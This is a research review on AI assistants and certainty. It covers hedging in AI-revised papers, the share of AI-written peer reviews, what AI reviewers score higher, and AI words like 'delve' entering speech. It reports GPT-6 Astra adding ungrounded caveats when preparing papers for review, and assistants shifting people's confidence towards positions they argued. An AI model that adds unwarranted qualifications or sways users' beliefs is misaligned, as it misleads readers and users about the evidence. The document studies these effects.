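The team then tested how reviewers and readers respond to this style. Two AI reviewers, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, used a 1-to-10 scale to score each model's polished paragraphs and the versions it wrote to address a reviewer's concerns. The versions addressing those concerns had more caveats and scored higher overall for all four models, by 1.29 points for GPT-5.5, 1.22 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.99 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.69 for Claude Opus 5.5.

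These versions differed in other ways too, so the team had Grok 4.7 delete only the ungrounded qualifications. Across 144 paragraphs, the average overall score fell by 0.82 and the average soundness score by 1.12. GPT-6 Astra's paragraphs lost 0.95, most of what they had gained, although the gain and the loss were averaged over slightly different sets of paragraphs. The deletions also shortened the paragraphs, and scores fell further when more words were cut, so some of the drop may reflect lost content.

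The reviewers' instructions encouraged this result, because reviewers were told to check whether the claims matched the evidence in the paragraph, and a claim narrowed to that evidence should score well. But the reviewers also rewarded excess caution. They criticised GPT-6 Astra's caveated paragraphs as overly cautious about five times as often as its polished ones, yet the reviews with this criticism still had a higher average score than the polished versions.

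*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) found that six AI reviewers scored confidently worded papers higher than hedged versions meant to have the same content. A caveat that narrows a paper's claims may therefore improve its score from an AI reviewer even when a cautious tone does not.

Human readers found the caveated versions harder to read, although the AI reviewers had rated them clearer. Four senior PhD students in computer science read 20 of GPT-6 Astra's paragraphs, ten polished and ten caveated, and never saw both versions of the same paragraph. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated ease of reading 5.75 for the polished versions and 5.05 for the caveated ones, and the effort needed to understand them 2.55 and 3.60. The authors seemed less certain in the caveated versions, with a rating of 3.38 out of 5 compared with 4.35 in the polished ones.

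Four people are too few to represent readers in general. They answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions, so the caveats did not stop them from finding the facts. The team did not show them the versions with only the caveats removed, so other changes in the rewrites may have affected their comparisons. Making a claim seem less certain can also be an improvement if the original was too strong.

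### Why some studies find hedges removed and others find caution added

Different instructions may explain why these results differ from those of Belem and colleagues, who found that models inflated certainty when they reworded scientific findings. Belem and colleagues asked models to paraphrase, to write news or to simplify, and none of these requests invites a model to question a claim. The added caution disappeared when *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* used a similarly neutral request, to polish the text. Polishing may still have strengthened some claims, because the published rates cover only claims that were softened, retracted or dropped.

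The models also differ. GPT-5.4, which both teams tested, tended to make claims more cautious in Belem and colleagues' news rewrites, but not in their X-ray paraphrases. It also softened a fifth of the authors' claims when asked to prepare them for review. The strongest evidence that models inflate certainty comes from Claude, Gemini and Qwen models, and the strongest evidence of defensive writing comes from GPT-6 Astra, which Belem and colleagues did not test.

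The starting text also matters. When Belem and colleagues sorted scientific findings by how certain they sounded, four of the five models raised the certainty of 50–75% of the most tentative ones and lowered that of 20–50% of the most confident ones. Models have more room to remove doubt from a tentative sentence and to add it to a confident one. The paragraphs in the defensive writing study came from writers who were taking a position and had added almost no caveats of this kind. This difference in starting text would make the two studies' results differ, though Belem and colleagues found that the effect of the starting text alone could not explain the lean towards certainty.

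Finally, the teams judged changes by different standards. Suppose a hospital counts infections on a single ward before and after a new cleaning routine and reports that the routine "caused" the fall. If an assistant changes this to "may have caused", the measure used by Belem and colleagues would count the change as distorting the source's certainty, even though it corrects an overclaim when judged against the evidence. The PhD students' check judged changes against the evidence, and most of GPT-6 Astra's retractions passed. Nobody has checked the findings in the certainty study against the underlying papers in this way, so some of the changes it counts as distortion may have improved the match with the evidence.

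A request for accuracy can also affect models differently. Peters and Chin-Yee found that models from 2023 to early 2025 were more likely to overgeneralise in summaries when told to avoid inaccuracies. GPT-6 Astra claimed less when asked to be accurate. The tasks differed, since the first study used summaries and the second used revisions, but advice based on the older models may no longer hold.

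Whether AI removes hedges depends on the model, the prompt and the starting text. Across a field, the effect depends on which assistants authors use and what they ask for. Papers may lose hedges when authors ask for polishing, but will probably gain caveats when authors ask GPT-6 Astra to prepare them for review.

Existing hedge counts cannot show whether AI is adding caution without evidence. The counts for machine learning and civil engineering end in 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, and cover only abstracts, which the defensive writing study did not analyse. Word lists would also miss much of the new caution. "These findings do not establish general applicability" contains none of the ten hedges that Jang and colleagues counted in machine-learning papers, but it does contain "establish", which is on their list of assertive words. Their method would therefore count this caveat as confident.

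The defensive writing study is too narrow to predict a trend. Its 20 papers are all in English and in computer science, and 14 come from one 2022 language technology conference. Each model answered each prompt only once. Writers in medicine and the humanities hedge differently, and people drafting clinical notes or ministerial statements do not have to anticipate peer reviewers. However, a prompt that warns of hostile journalists or opposition questions might have a similar effect on official texts, and this would be easy to test.

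### Adjusting how much caution a model adds

Developers can change this behaviour between releases. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) announced a chat model with fewer "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", after users had complained that its predecessor was too cautious. The change was meant to reduce both unnecessary caution and unnecessary certainty. The announcement concerns everyday conversation, though, and the later GPT-5.5 added more caveats to papers than GPT-5.2 had.

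Users can also adjust this caution through prompts. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, suggests prompts to counter habits observed in GPT-6 Astra. One tells the model to avoid "vague qualifiers" and unrequested "X, not Y" contrasts. GPT-6 Astra uses a similar contrast when it describes results as supporting one conclusion "rather than establishing" a broader one. The guide addresses general writing and agent work, and nobody has tested whether its prompts reduce ungrounded qualifications without also restoring overclaims.

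A more cautious approach is to separate checking from rewriting. A writer could ask one assistant only to polish and another to list doubtful claims, then use the data to decide which claims to change. A second model can also check whether polishing altered any claims, but its reliability depends on its instructions. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) planted changes such as "often" to "always" in 80 passages and found that AI judges approved many more of them when another model had reworded the surrounding prose. Adding a short instruction to check qualifications, frequency and scope cut wrongful approvals by 24 to 76 percentage points, depending on the judge.

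## Peer reviews written by AI and the claims AI reviewers reward

Authors learn most directly from peer reviewers that a claim is too strong. Reviewers can lead authors to add a caveat by asking for a missing limitation, or to remove one by complaining that a contribution sounds minor. Authors also write with reviewers in mind, so if AI assistants now write many reviews, the assistants' preferences could change how researchers express doubt, including researchers who draft every word themselves.

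### How many reviews AI writes

The earliest estimates cover reviews from roughly the first year after ChatGPT's release. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) estimated that AI had substantially modified or produced between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at four AI conferences. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites another estimate, based on whole reviews, that at least 15.8% of reviews at ICLR 2024 had AI help.

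Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran a Pangram classifier on about 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026. The classifier sorts texts into five categories, from fully human-written to fully AI-generated. It labeled 15,899 of the reviews (21%) fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. As a check, Emi also ran it on reviews from 2022, and it labeled none of them fully AI-generated.

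Reviews that a person wrote and an AI polished are harder to classify. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested detectors on reviews from 2017 or earlier and on AI versions of them. One of them, Pangram, identified 98.3% of the fully AI-generated reviews and flagged none of the human ones, but it labelled 3.1% of the polished ones as AI-generated. About 39% of the ICLR 2026 reviews were labelled partly AI-assisted. Even if all of those were polished human reviews, a 3.1% error rate would account for only about one of the 21 percentage points.

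The error could be larger for other kinds of mixed review. Some reviewers give an assistant their main points and have it write the review. Others upload the paper when they ask for polishing, and the assistant can then add points of its own. Detectors may label such reviews as fully AI-generated, so the 21% is a better estimate of how many reviews an AI worded than of how many papers an AI judged.

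Conference rules limit this use only loosely. ICLR allows reviewers to use an LLM if they disclose it and take responsibility for the output, although having one write the whole review may breach its code of ethics. ICML 2026 banned some reviewers from using LLMs and allowed others limited help. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban said in an anonymous survey afterwards that they had used an LLM anyway. Only 1,486 of more than 17,000 reviewers answered, so the true rate could be quite different.

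### What AI-written reviews discuss

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai and colleagues compared human and AI-written reviews of about 9,000 ICLR 2026 papers. Each paper had one review that Pangram labeled fully human and one that it labeled fully AI-generated. The researchers used GPT-4o to list the strengths and weaknesses that each review mentioned. Because both reviews concern the same paper, differences between papers cannot explain the results.

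About 17% of the human reviews praised a paper's clarity, and the AI reviews did so about a third less often. Human reviewers were also 58% more likely to criticise poor clarity and 32% more likely to comment on relevance. The AI reviews were 136% more likely to mention reproducibility and 84% more likely to mention scalability. Emi found that AI reviews are longer, which could explain why they mention some topics more often but not why they mention clarity less.

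The AI reviews also gave higher scores. The paper's abstract reports a gap of a full point, but the averages in its results are 4.43 for AI reviews and 4.13 for human ones, a gap of 0.3. Emi likewise found that scores rose as AI involvement increased, and concluded that reviewers were handing over their judgement to AI as well as their wording.

The people who delegate reviews may also differ from those who don't. In the 2023–24 estimates, reviews whose writers reported low confidence contained more AI text, and an unsure reviewer might give a higher score with or without AI. Pairing reviews of the same paper does not rule this out, because different people submitted them.

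None of these results show how often reviewers said that a claim went too far. AI reviewers can do this. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, two AI reviewers made 0.42 fewer criticisms of overclaiming per review when GPT-6 Astra had revised a paragraph to address a reviewer's concerns than when it had only polished the paragraph. It is still unclear whether AI reviewers ask for caveats as often as human reviewers do, and in the right places.

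### Similar reviews and their effect on decisions

AI-written reviews resemble one another more than other reviews do. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) uses embeddings to compare ICLR 2026 reviews of different papers. The average similarity was 0.486 among fully AI-generated reviews and 0.467 among all the others. The gap is small, but it appeared in all 21 subject areas and was slightly wider for the weaknesses and questions alone. Many of the other reviews had some AI help too, so the gap with purely human reviews might be bigger.

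The team found a much larger difference when it had GPT-5.1 and Claude review 60 papers. The similarity between reviews of different papers averaged 0.646 for GPT-5.1 and 0.553 for Claude, compared with 0.470 for the reviews ICLR received. Stock questions explain part of this similarity. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the ICLR reviews appeared for fewer than 1%. Real reviewers use a variety of assistants and prompts, which may be why the gap is smaller at the conference.

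If two of a paper's reviewers use the same assistant, its authors may receive the same request for a caveat twice and mistake it for independent agreement. Both reviewers may also miss an overstated claim that a third person would have questioned.

Individual AI reviews may still be good. AAAI-26, a general AI conference, added a clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of 22,977 papers. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), survey respondents preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found AI reviews better than those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. But a review that is better than the average human one can still add little if the paper's other reviews make the same points.

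Evidence on how AI reviews affect acceptance is mixed. *The AI Review Lottery* compared pairs of AI-assisted and human reviews from ICLR 2024 and estimated that the AI-assisted review gave the higher score in 53.4% of pairs. It concludes that such reviews raise acceptance rates. For ICLR 2026, Baumann and colleagues tested how well scores predicted the final decision on 8,015 papers that had both kinds of review. A random accepted paper had a higher average human score than a random rejected one about 82% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 71% for AI scores. The human average usually comes from more reviews, which makes it less noisy, and the senior researchers who make the decisions may have discounted reviews they recognised as AI-written.

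The ICML experiment has the strongest design because it assigned its two policies on AI use at random. Allowing limited AI help made reviews 5.5–7% longer but had almost no effect on decisions, scores or reviewers' stated confidence. Many reviewers under the ban used an LLM, so the experiment measured the effect of permitting AI help rather than the effect of using it. The other policy allowed help only with understanding papers and polishing reviews, so the result does not show that a fully AI-generated review is harmless.

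### Confident and hedged versions of the same paper

Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested how an AI reviewer responds to confident and hedged wording. They took 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, half accepted and half rejected, and had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a hedged version of each. They instructed it to leave the results and the scope of the claims unchanged. As an example, they use their own introduction, which describes studying such effects as "challenging". This became "a clear methodological challenge" in the confident version and "appears challenging" in the hedged one.

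The original papers had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the hedged versions 13.6. The rates for boosters were 1.9, 3.2 and 0.7, respectively. Six AI reviewers scored every version from 1 to 10, seeing one version at a time. The first two columns of figures show how often one version scored higher than the other, and the remaining papers were ties.

| AI reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Average score: original | Average score: confident | Average score: hedged |
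|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 |

All six reviewers favoured the confident version. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their hedged version. All six also rated the confident versions higher for soundness, significance and evidence, although both versions reported the same experiments.

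Comparing the scores with those of the originals shows that the AI reviewers mostly penalized hedging rather than rewarding confidence. Every reviewer scored the hedged versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored the confident versions significantly lower than the originals. The rewriting also deleted every mention of an appendix, so both rewritten versions may have lost some credit for supporting material.

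The originals contained so few hedges that the confident versions lost less than one per 1,000 words, while the hedged versions gained about twelve. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a machine-learning paper becomes far more tentative than readers in its field expect, but it shows much less about the effect of deleting a few hedges in an ordinary edit.

Some of the lower scores may also be fair, because the hedged versions did not make exactly the same claims. Saying that a method is "intended to" do something is a weaker claim than saying that it does it. On an automated check of factual consistency with the original, where 1 is perfect, the hedged versions scored 0.895 and the confident versions 0.965.

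The team used the same method to make papers read as if a native or a non-native English speaker had written them, without introducing mistakes. This made almost no difference to the overall scores. Human reviewers may respond differently. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite a small experiment in which reviewers rated the same abstracts lower when the English seemed non-native. The team did not show its confident and hedged versions to human reviewers.

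### Hedges and boosters tested separately

The confident and hedged versions differ in both hedges and boosters, so the team ran three further tests with three of the reviewers. A program added or removed words on fixed lists without changing the surrounding text. Each cell gives the percentage of papers whose score rose after the change, then the percentage whose score fell.

| Change | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
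|---|---|---|---|
| Add hedges to the confident version | 7 / 23 | 6 / 39 | 26 / 40 |
| Remove boosters from the confident version | 14 / 15 | 14 / 23 | 28 / 31 |
| Add boosters to the hedged version | 7 / 21 | 12 / 23 | 22 / 37 |

Adding hedges lowered scores for all three reviewers, even with the boosters left in. Removing boosters made a significant difference only for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding boosters to the hedged version lowered scores for all three, although it should have made the text sound more certain. Macharla Vasu and colleagues conclude that a booster's effect depends on its context. A text that puts "clearly" beside "may" does send mixed signals.

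A simpler explanation is that a program inserting words by rule produces clumsy sentences. Both changes that inserted words lowered scores, while the change that only deleted words had little effect. Clumsiness cannot fully explain the lower scores, because the hedged versions in the main experiment also scored lower even though Claude Opus 5 had rewritten them as fluent prose. But it may exaggerate the effect in the separate test of hedges.

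### Scattered hedges and stated limits

These results seem to contradict the finding in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* that AI reviewers lower their scores when someone deletes a paragraph's caveats, but the two studies changed different things. For example, one author might write that a hospital's new cleaning routine "appears to have reduced" infections. Another might write that the routine reduced infections and add, "These results do not establish that the routine would work in other hospitals."

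The first author sounds less sure of the finding and gives no reason. The second stands by the finding but identifies a conclusion that the evidence does not support. Macharla Vasu and colleagues added hedges like the first author's throughout whole papers, while the caveats in the other study were mostly like the second author's.

The reviewers' tasks also differed. In the caveat study, they judged a single paragraph against its own evidence, and after the deletions they complained of broad claims and undiscussed limitations. A hedging word such as "appears" would not address either complaint. In the other experiment, the reviewers had the paper's full main text, including its tables, and could check more of the claims.

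The two findings are therefore compatible, but this explanation is untested. The studies used different texts and different reviewer models. A direct test would give the same reviewers four versions of each paper, varying whether it contains scattered hedges and whether it states its limits.

### What authors stand to gain

An author who wants a high score from an AI reviewer would do best to state findings firmly and put the limits in separate sentences. This is good writing when the limits are real, because readers learn exactly where a result stops. But AI reviewers penalised hedges whether or not the evidence justified them, and rewarded caveats that were often redundant. An author who followed both incentives could remove a hedge the paper needed and add a caveat that told readers nothing.

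Most machine-learning authors have little incentive to remove hedges. Their papers already contain few, and the confident versions scored little or no higher than the originals. The average penalty for heavy hedging ranged from 0.07 points with GPT-5.5 to 0.94 with GLM 4.7. When the same model reviewed the same paper repeatedly, its scores typically varied by 0.5 to 1.2 points, so an individual author might never notice the penalty. The penalty could matter more in fields such as philosophy and applied linguistics, where authors normally hedge much more, but the experiment covered only machine learning.

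Authors do not need to know what AI reviewers prefer, because they can ask an assistant to revise a paper in response to a review. Baumann and colleagues gave a model 60 papers with AI reviews of them and had it rewrite the papers without human help, for about $0.25 each. Scores from AI reviewers rose by an average of 0.45 points. The rewrites contained more hedges, such as "may" and "suggests", and more words of emphasis, such as "strong" and "robust". Some also included interpretations that the experiments did not support. Adding hedges evidently does not have to lower a score when a paper changes in other ways too, but the test does not show which changes raised the scores.

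The rewrites also made the papers more alike, raising the average similarity between their abstracts and introductions from 0.497 to 0.529. If many authors revise this way before submitting, AI review could make papers more uniform even at conferences where every official reviewer is human.

In an experiment, NeurIPS 2026 randomly assigned reviewers to work alone, with an LLM they could use freely, or with a more structured assistant. Senior reviewers judge the reviews without knowing which group they came from. Researchers could also count how often each group told authors to narrow a claim and check those requests against the papers. This would show whether AI help makes reviewers better or worse at catching overstatement.

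## Whether people take up AI wording when they speak for themselves

A researcher who has never used the word "delve" can publish a paper containing it because an AI assistant added it. A rise in AI-favoured words in papers therefore doesn't show that authors have absorbed them. Unscripted speech is a better test because the speakers aren't reading from a draft. If "delve" becomes more common there, it has probably entered people's own vocabulary.

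Some speech doesn't show whether people have taken up AI wording themselves. Academics often read their talks from notes that an assistant may have drafted, and podcast hosts may be reading a script. To find out, researchers need recordings of spontaneous conversation from both before and after ChatGPT's release.

### Finding unscripted conversation

The largest study is *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024). Its latest version, from July 2026, covers 824,634 English-language podcast episodes, about 737,000 hours of talk, published between 2017 and April 2026. The team first kept only episodes in which at least two people took turns speaking. Three listeners then rated clips from 399 episodes for signs of unplanned speech, such as filler words, repetitions and self-corrections. The team trained a classifier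 on these ratings, with an accuracy of about 90%, and used it to remove scripted episodes.

The team identified the words ChatGPT favours by having GPT models edit scientific abstracts and comparing how many abstracts contained each word before and after editing. "Delve" ranked first.

### Estimating speech without ChatGPT

Nobody can observe how people would have talked if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, so the team estimated it with a synthetic control. Economists used this method to judge California's tobacco control programme by comparing the state with a weighted blend of other states. Here, other words take the place of the other states:

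1. For each month, calculate the share of episodes that contain "delve" at least once.
2. Pick 100 "donor" words whose use followed the most similar course in the six years before ChatGPT. Leave out words close in meaning to "delve", which might lose ground to it, and words that ChatGPT itself overuses or underuses.
3. Find the weighted blend of donors that best reproduces the history of "delve" up to ChatGPT's release.
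4. Carry the same blend forward as an estimate of how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT.
5. Compare the estimate with what people said.

If the blend predicts that 1% of episodes will contain "delve" and 1.44% do, use is 44% above the expected level.

The team then ran the same procedure on each of the 100 donor words, as if ChatGPT had favoured that word instead. After the release, no donor word diverged from its own blend as much as "delve" did, relative to how well the blend had fitted before. "Delve" ranks first of 101 words, which would happen by chance about 1% of the time.

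The method assumes that ChatGPT did not change how often people say the donor words, which the team cannot guarantee because ChatGPT might affect the whole language. If it made the donor words more common too, the estimate for "delve" would be too low.

### The rise and fall of "delve" in podcasts

The table shows how far use of "delve" was above or below its expected level in the second year after ChatGPT's release and in the last six months of the data.

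| Podcasts | 13–18 months after release | Last six months, to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| General sample of all topics | +9% | −35% |
| Sports | −7% | – |

The rise was largest where speakers were most likely to be reading AI-assisted text. In science and technology, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 63%. The rise peaked around mid-2024 and then reversed. The later figures are less certain because they rely on a blend projected more than three years past the data the team used to build it.

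Other words also became more common in the science and technology podcasts. Yakura and colleagues tested 3,535 words and looked closely at the 36 that ChatGPT favours most. Compared with their synthetic controls, 28 of these became more common, 13 of them clearly, and eight became less common, two of them clearly. On average, the growth of the 36 words sped up by about 7% a year, compared with about 3% for the most favoured tenth of the vocabulary and under 1% for the vocabulary as a whole. The change was therefore greatest in the words ChatGPT favours most, rather than general across speech on these podcasts. The team also tried 28 earlier dates as the starting point and found no similar acceleration.

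Counts of some of these words would include unrelated uses, such as Taylor Swift and the programming language for "swift", so the team had a language model check each occurrence and discard the wrong senses.

In speech, "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed above their expected levels, but "underscore" has fallen. GPT models are nearly as likely to insert "underscore" as "delve", and its frequency in papers at the CHI conference rose tenfold between 2022 and 2026. The contrast suggests that AI assistants wrote most of the extra uses in papers and that authors did not start saying the word themselves.

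The podcast data cannot show where a speaker picked up a word. Someone who has never used ChatGPT might get "meticulous" from a colleague or a newspaper.

### A smaller study with an uneven rise

In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) collected 22.1 million words from 17 conversational science and technology podcasts, about half from before 2022 and half from after, with the same number of episodes from each podcast in both periods. They looked for 34 words that earlier research had linked to AI and found 20.

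Fourteen of the 20 words became more common and six became less common. Their weighted average rose by about 23%, while that of 87 synonyms, such as "explore" and "examine" for "delve", rose by only about 3%, which could be chance. Individually, only "surpass", "boast", "strategically", "align" and "significant" clearly rose. "Realm" and "crucial", which assistants also overuse, clearly declined.

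Use of "delve" rose by 47% in this smaller study, almost the same as in the larger one, but the rise was not statistically significant. The word is so rare in speech that this was an increase from roughly 30 uses to 50 in the entire collection.

The rise in "align" may reflect a change in topic, since people now talk about aligning AI with human values. Some of the rise could also come from the vocabulary of one host and his guests. The comparison matched the number of episodes but not their length, and the Lex Fridman podcast supplied 21% of the words in the earlier period and 31% in the later one.

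Anderson and colleagues do not determine the cause. Several of these words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so AI may only have sped up an existing trend, and comparing two periods cannot separate AI's effect from that trend. The synthetic control does account for earlier trends, so it gives stronger evidence that ChatGPT had an effect.

### Picking up a word in a short game

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment, with a plan they had registered in advance, to see whether talking to a chatbot is enough to change someone's choice of words. Each of the 496 participants played a picture game with a chatbot based on GPT-4o:

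1. The chatbot described one of six pictures, and the participant had to pick it out. The team had secretly told the chatbot to use one word from each of nine pairs, such as "mug" or "cup" and "fix" or "repair". Which word it used was random.
2. The participant then described the right picture aloud. There were 12 rounds, and the chatbot used each of its nine words four times.
3. For three minutes, the participant did unrelated number and pattern puzzles.
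4. With the chatbot gone, the participant described three new pictures aloud for an imagined future player.

During the game, participants used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the alternative 17% of the time. After the puzzles, they used the chatbot's word for the new pictures 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. When the team then showed them both words and asked which they preferred, they chose the chatbot's word 63% of the time. Only 15 of the 496 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

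Because the team assigned the words at random, the difference must come from the chatbot. The puzzles make it unlikely that people were echoing the last sentence they read, and the new pictures show that they were not just repeating a description.

However, three minutes is too short to show much about how people will speak the next day. People commonly reuse a word they have recently come across, and the effect may wear off within hours. Yakura and colleagues call their result "an early signal" of lasting change. A follow-up session a week later would be a much better test.

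The task may also have encouraged reuse, because participants were describing pictures for someone who would play the same game, and the chatbot's words had just worked in it. This could explain why the preference was weaker when they only had to choose a word for themselves. Participants also already knew both words in each pair, so the experiment shows that a chatbot can influence which of two familiar words people use. The rise of "delve" may require people to start saying a word they previously only read.

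### Adapting to chatbots and to people

People in conversation always borrow from one another, so part of what looks like AI influence may be ordinary. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured this borrowing in real ChatGPT conversations and in conversations between people. The score for a given word or type of word is

score = P(reply contains it, given that the previous message did) − P(reply contains it)

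If a user writes "patient" in 10% of all replies but in 24% of replies to messages that contain "patient", the score is 0.14. The table gives average English scores for 100 common nouns, then for function words such as articles, pronouns and conjunctions.

| Who is replying | Nouns | Function words |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, to its users | 0.442 | 0.068 |
| Users, to ChatGPT | 0.141 | 0.035 |
| People in everyday conversation | 0.132 | 0.036 |
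| People in a technical support chat | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Users adapted to ChatGPT about as much as people adapt to one another, except that they followed its use of negative words, such as "not", more than people in the other two settings followed each other's. ChatGPT adapted to users far more than they adapted to it, and this imbalance appeared in all eight languages that Blevins studied.

The ChatGPT conversations involved only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the comparisons with human conversation cover only English. The scores measure adaptation within a conversation, not whether it lasts afterward.

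Other research is mixed. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites laboratory work in which people matched a partner's vocabulary more closely when they believed the partner was a computer. In *Mind the Style*, by Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026), people had to find an embassy on a map with help from a friendly or blunt chatbot, and they adapted to its style in only a few features. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), people practised comforting others with an AI coach. In 26% of the coached group's conversations, they reused a phrase of at least three words from the coach's examples, such as "tell me more", but their replies did not become uniform or start to sound like an AI.

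Even ordinary levels of borrowing could change how people speak, because so many people borrow from the same few chatbots. By comparison, a friend who loves the word "meticulous" influences a few dozen people. Yakura and colleagues simulated a network of speakers who copy one another, in which one speaker never gave up a particular word. The word spread much further when that speaker was connected to many others, and it reached speakers who had no direct contact with the source. ChatGPT often repeats users' own words back to them, which may weaken this effect.

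### Why speakers drop AI-marked words

"Delve" became less common in papers as well as in speech. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) found that "delve" and "intricate" began to decline in preprint abstracts in spring 2024, just after researchers publicly identified them as typical of ChatGPT. According to Anderson and colleagues, "delve" fell from about 22 uses per million words in PubMed abstracts in 2024 to about 15 in early 2025.

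People may be avoiding words associated with AI, or newer models may produce them less. Kosch and colleagues favour the second explanation for CHI papers, because authors trying to hide AI use should have dropped all the well-known marker words, but they dropped only some. Yakura and colleagues found that the models' tendency to use "delve" weakened with each generation. In one set of abstracts, editing with GPT-3.5 multiplied the odds of the word appearing by about 380, compared with about 100 for GPT-4 Turbo and 40 for GPT-4o. Editing with GPT-5 made the word slightly less likely to appear than in the original texts. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) lists both explanations without choosing between them.

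Speech helps to show whether people use "delve" less because the models stopped using it or because they are avoiding it. If the models' change were the only cause, people should return to their old habits, but they now seem to use the word less than they did before ChatGPT. In the general sample of podcasts, use barely rose and then fell 35% below the expected level, which suggests that even people who had never taken up the word began avoiding it. GPT-5's low use of "delve" might account for some of this, as might an error in the projected baseline, but avoidance is the more plausible explanation.

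Yakura and colleagues offer a reason from sociolinguistics, that words convey a speaker's group membership as well as meaning. Once listeners associate "delve" with chatbots, a speaker who wants to sound sincere has a motive to say "look into" instead. Non-native speakers who rely on assistants for formal English may be judged most harshly, since listeners may take such words as a sign of low skill or careless AI use.

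People can only avoid AI wording that they notice, however. "Delve" became notorious because researchers published lists of typical AI words and journalists wrote about them. It is harder to notice that an assistant uses "may" slightly less often than a person would. A public backlash is therefore unlikely to stop people from absorbing an assistant's level of certainty, if they absorb it at all.

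### Whether an AI's confidence rubs off on people

Some evidence suggests that confidence passes between people. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which pairs who made decisions together came to express similar levels of confidence aloud, and most pairs settled on the same set of expressions for it.

Li and colleagues tested whether the same happens with an AI. They gave 270 American adults eight facts about a person, such as age, occupation and weekly working hours, and asked whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants rated their confidence in each answer on a slider from 51% to 100%. They answered 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI and another 40 alone. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its stated confidence averaged 80.4%.

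The researchers measured the gap between each participant's average confidence and the AI's. The gap narrowed while the AI was present, and about 70% of that narrowing remained afterwards. Participants' accuracy did not change. They were right about 64% of the time when working alone, so anyone whose confidence rose towards 80% became more overconfident.

The lasting effect was clear among participants who received no feedback. The other half learned after each question whether they had been right, and for them the effect was too small to be statistically significant. Researchers and civil servants are more like the group without feedback, since they rarely find out quickly whether a claim they made was correct.

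The main weakness is that no group answered all 120 questions without the AI, so practice or fatigue might explain part of the change, although the gap did narrow when the AI appeared. The answers were also all numbers on a slider, and someone who moves from 70% to 78% might still use the same words as before.

In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) had 300 people plan four events, such as a camping trip and a dinner party. They randomly chose 146 to see a plan from ChatGPT for the second and third events, and the rest served as a comparison group. Everyone planned the first and fourth alone. Before the fourth event, those who had seen the AI plans were no more confident in themselves than those who had not. Self-confidence had fallen slightly in both groups.

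They did find a change during the events with AI help. They conclude that advice raised people's confidence in their own planning, but the evidence is weak. Average confidence afterwards did not differ between the two groups, and the advice only weakened the link between people's confidence before and after.

These results may not conflict. Participants in the first study saw the AI's confidence 40 times, each time as a percentage, while those in the second read two plans without percentages. Most people who draft with an assistant are closer to the second group, because they see confident prose without percentages, but they see it for months rather than in two plans.

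Assistants can also make people more confident in a particular claim. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), conversations with an assistant moved people's confidence by 43 to 46 percentage points towards the position it argued for. When people received no feedback, the shift was about the same whether the assistant had been helpful or unhelpful in earlier conversations. Someone persuaded this way will probably state the claim more firmly to colleagues, but this is a change of opinion, and they may express doubt about everything else as before.

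### Hedges in speech

No published study appears to have tested whether people have come to hedge more or less in unscripted speech since ChatGPT's release. Whether people who take up an assistant's vocabulary also take up its certainty is therefore untested.

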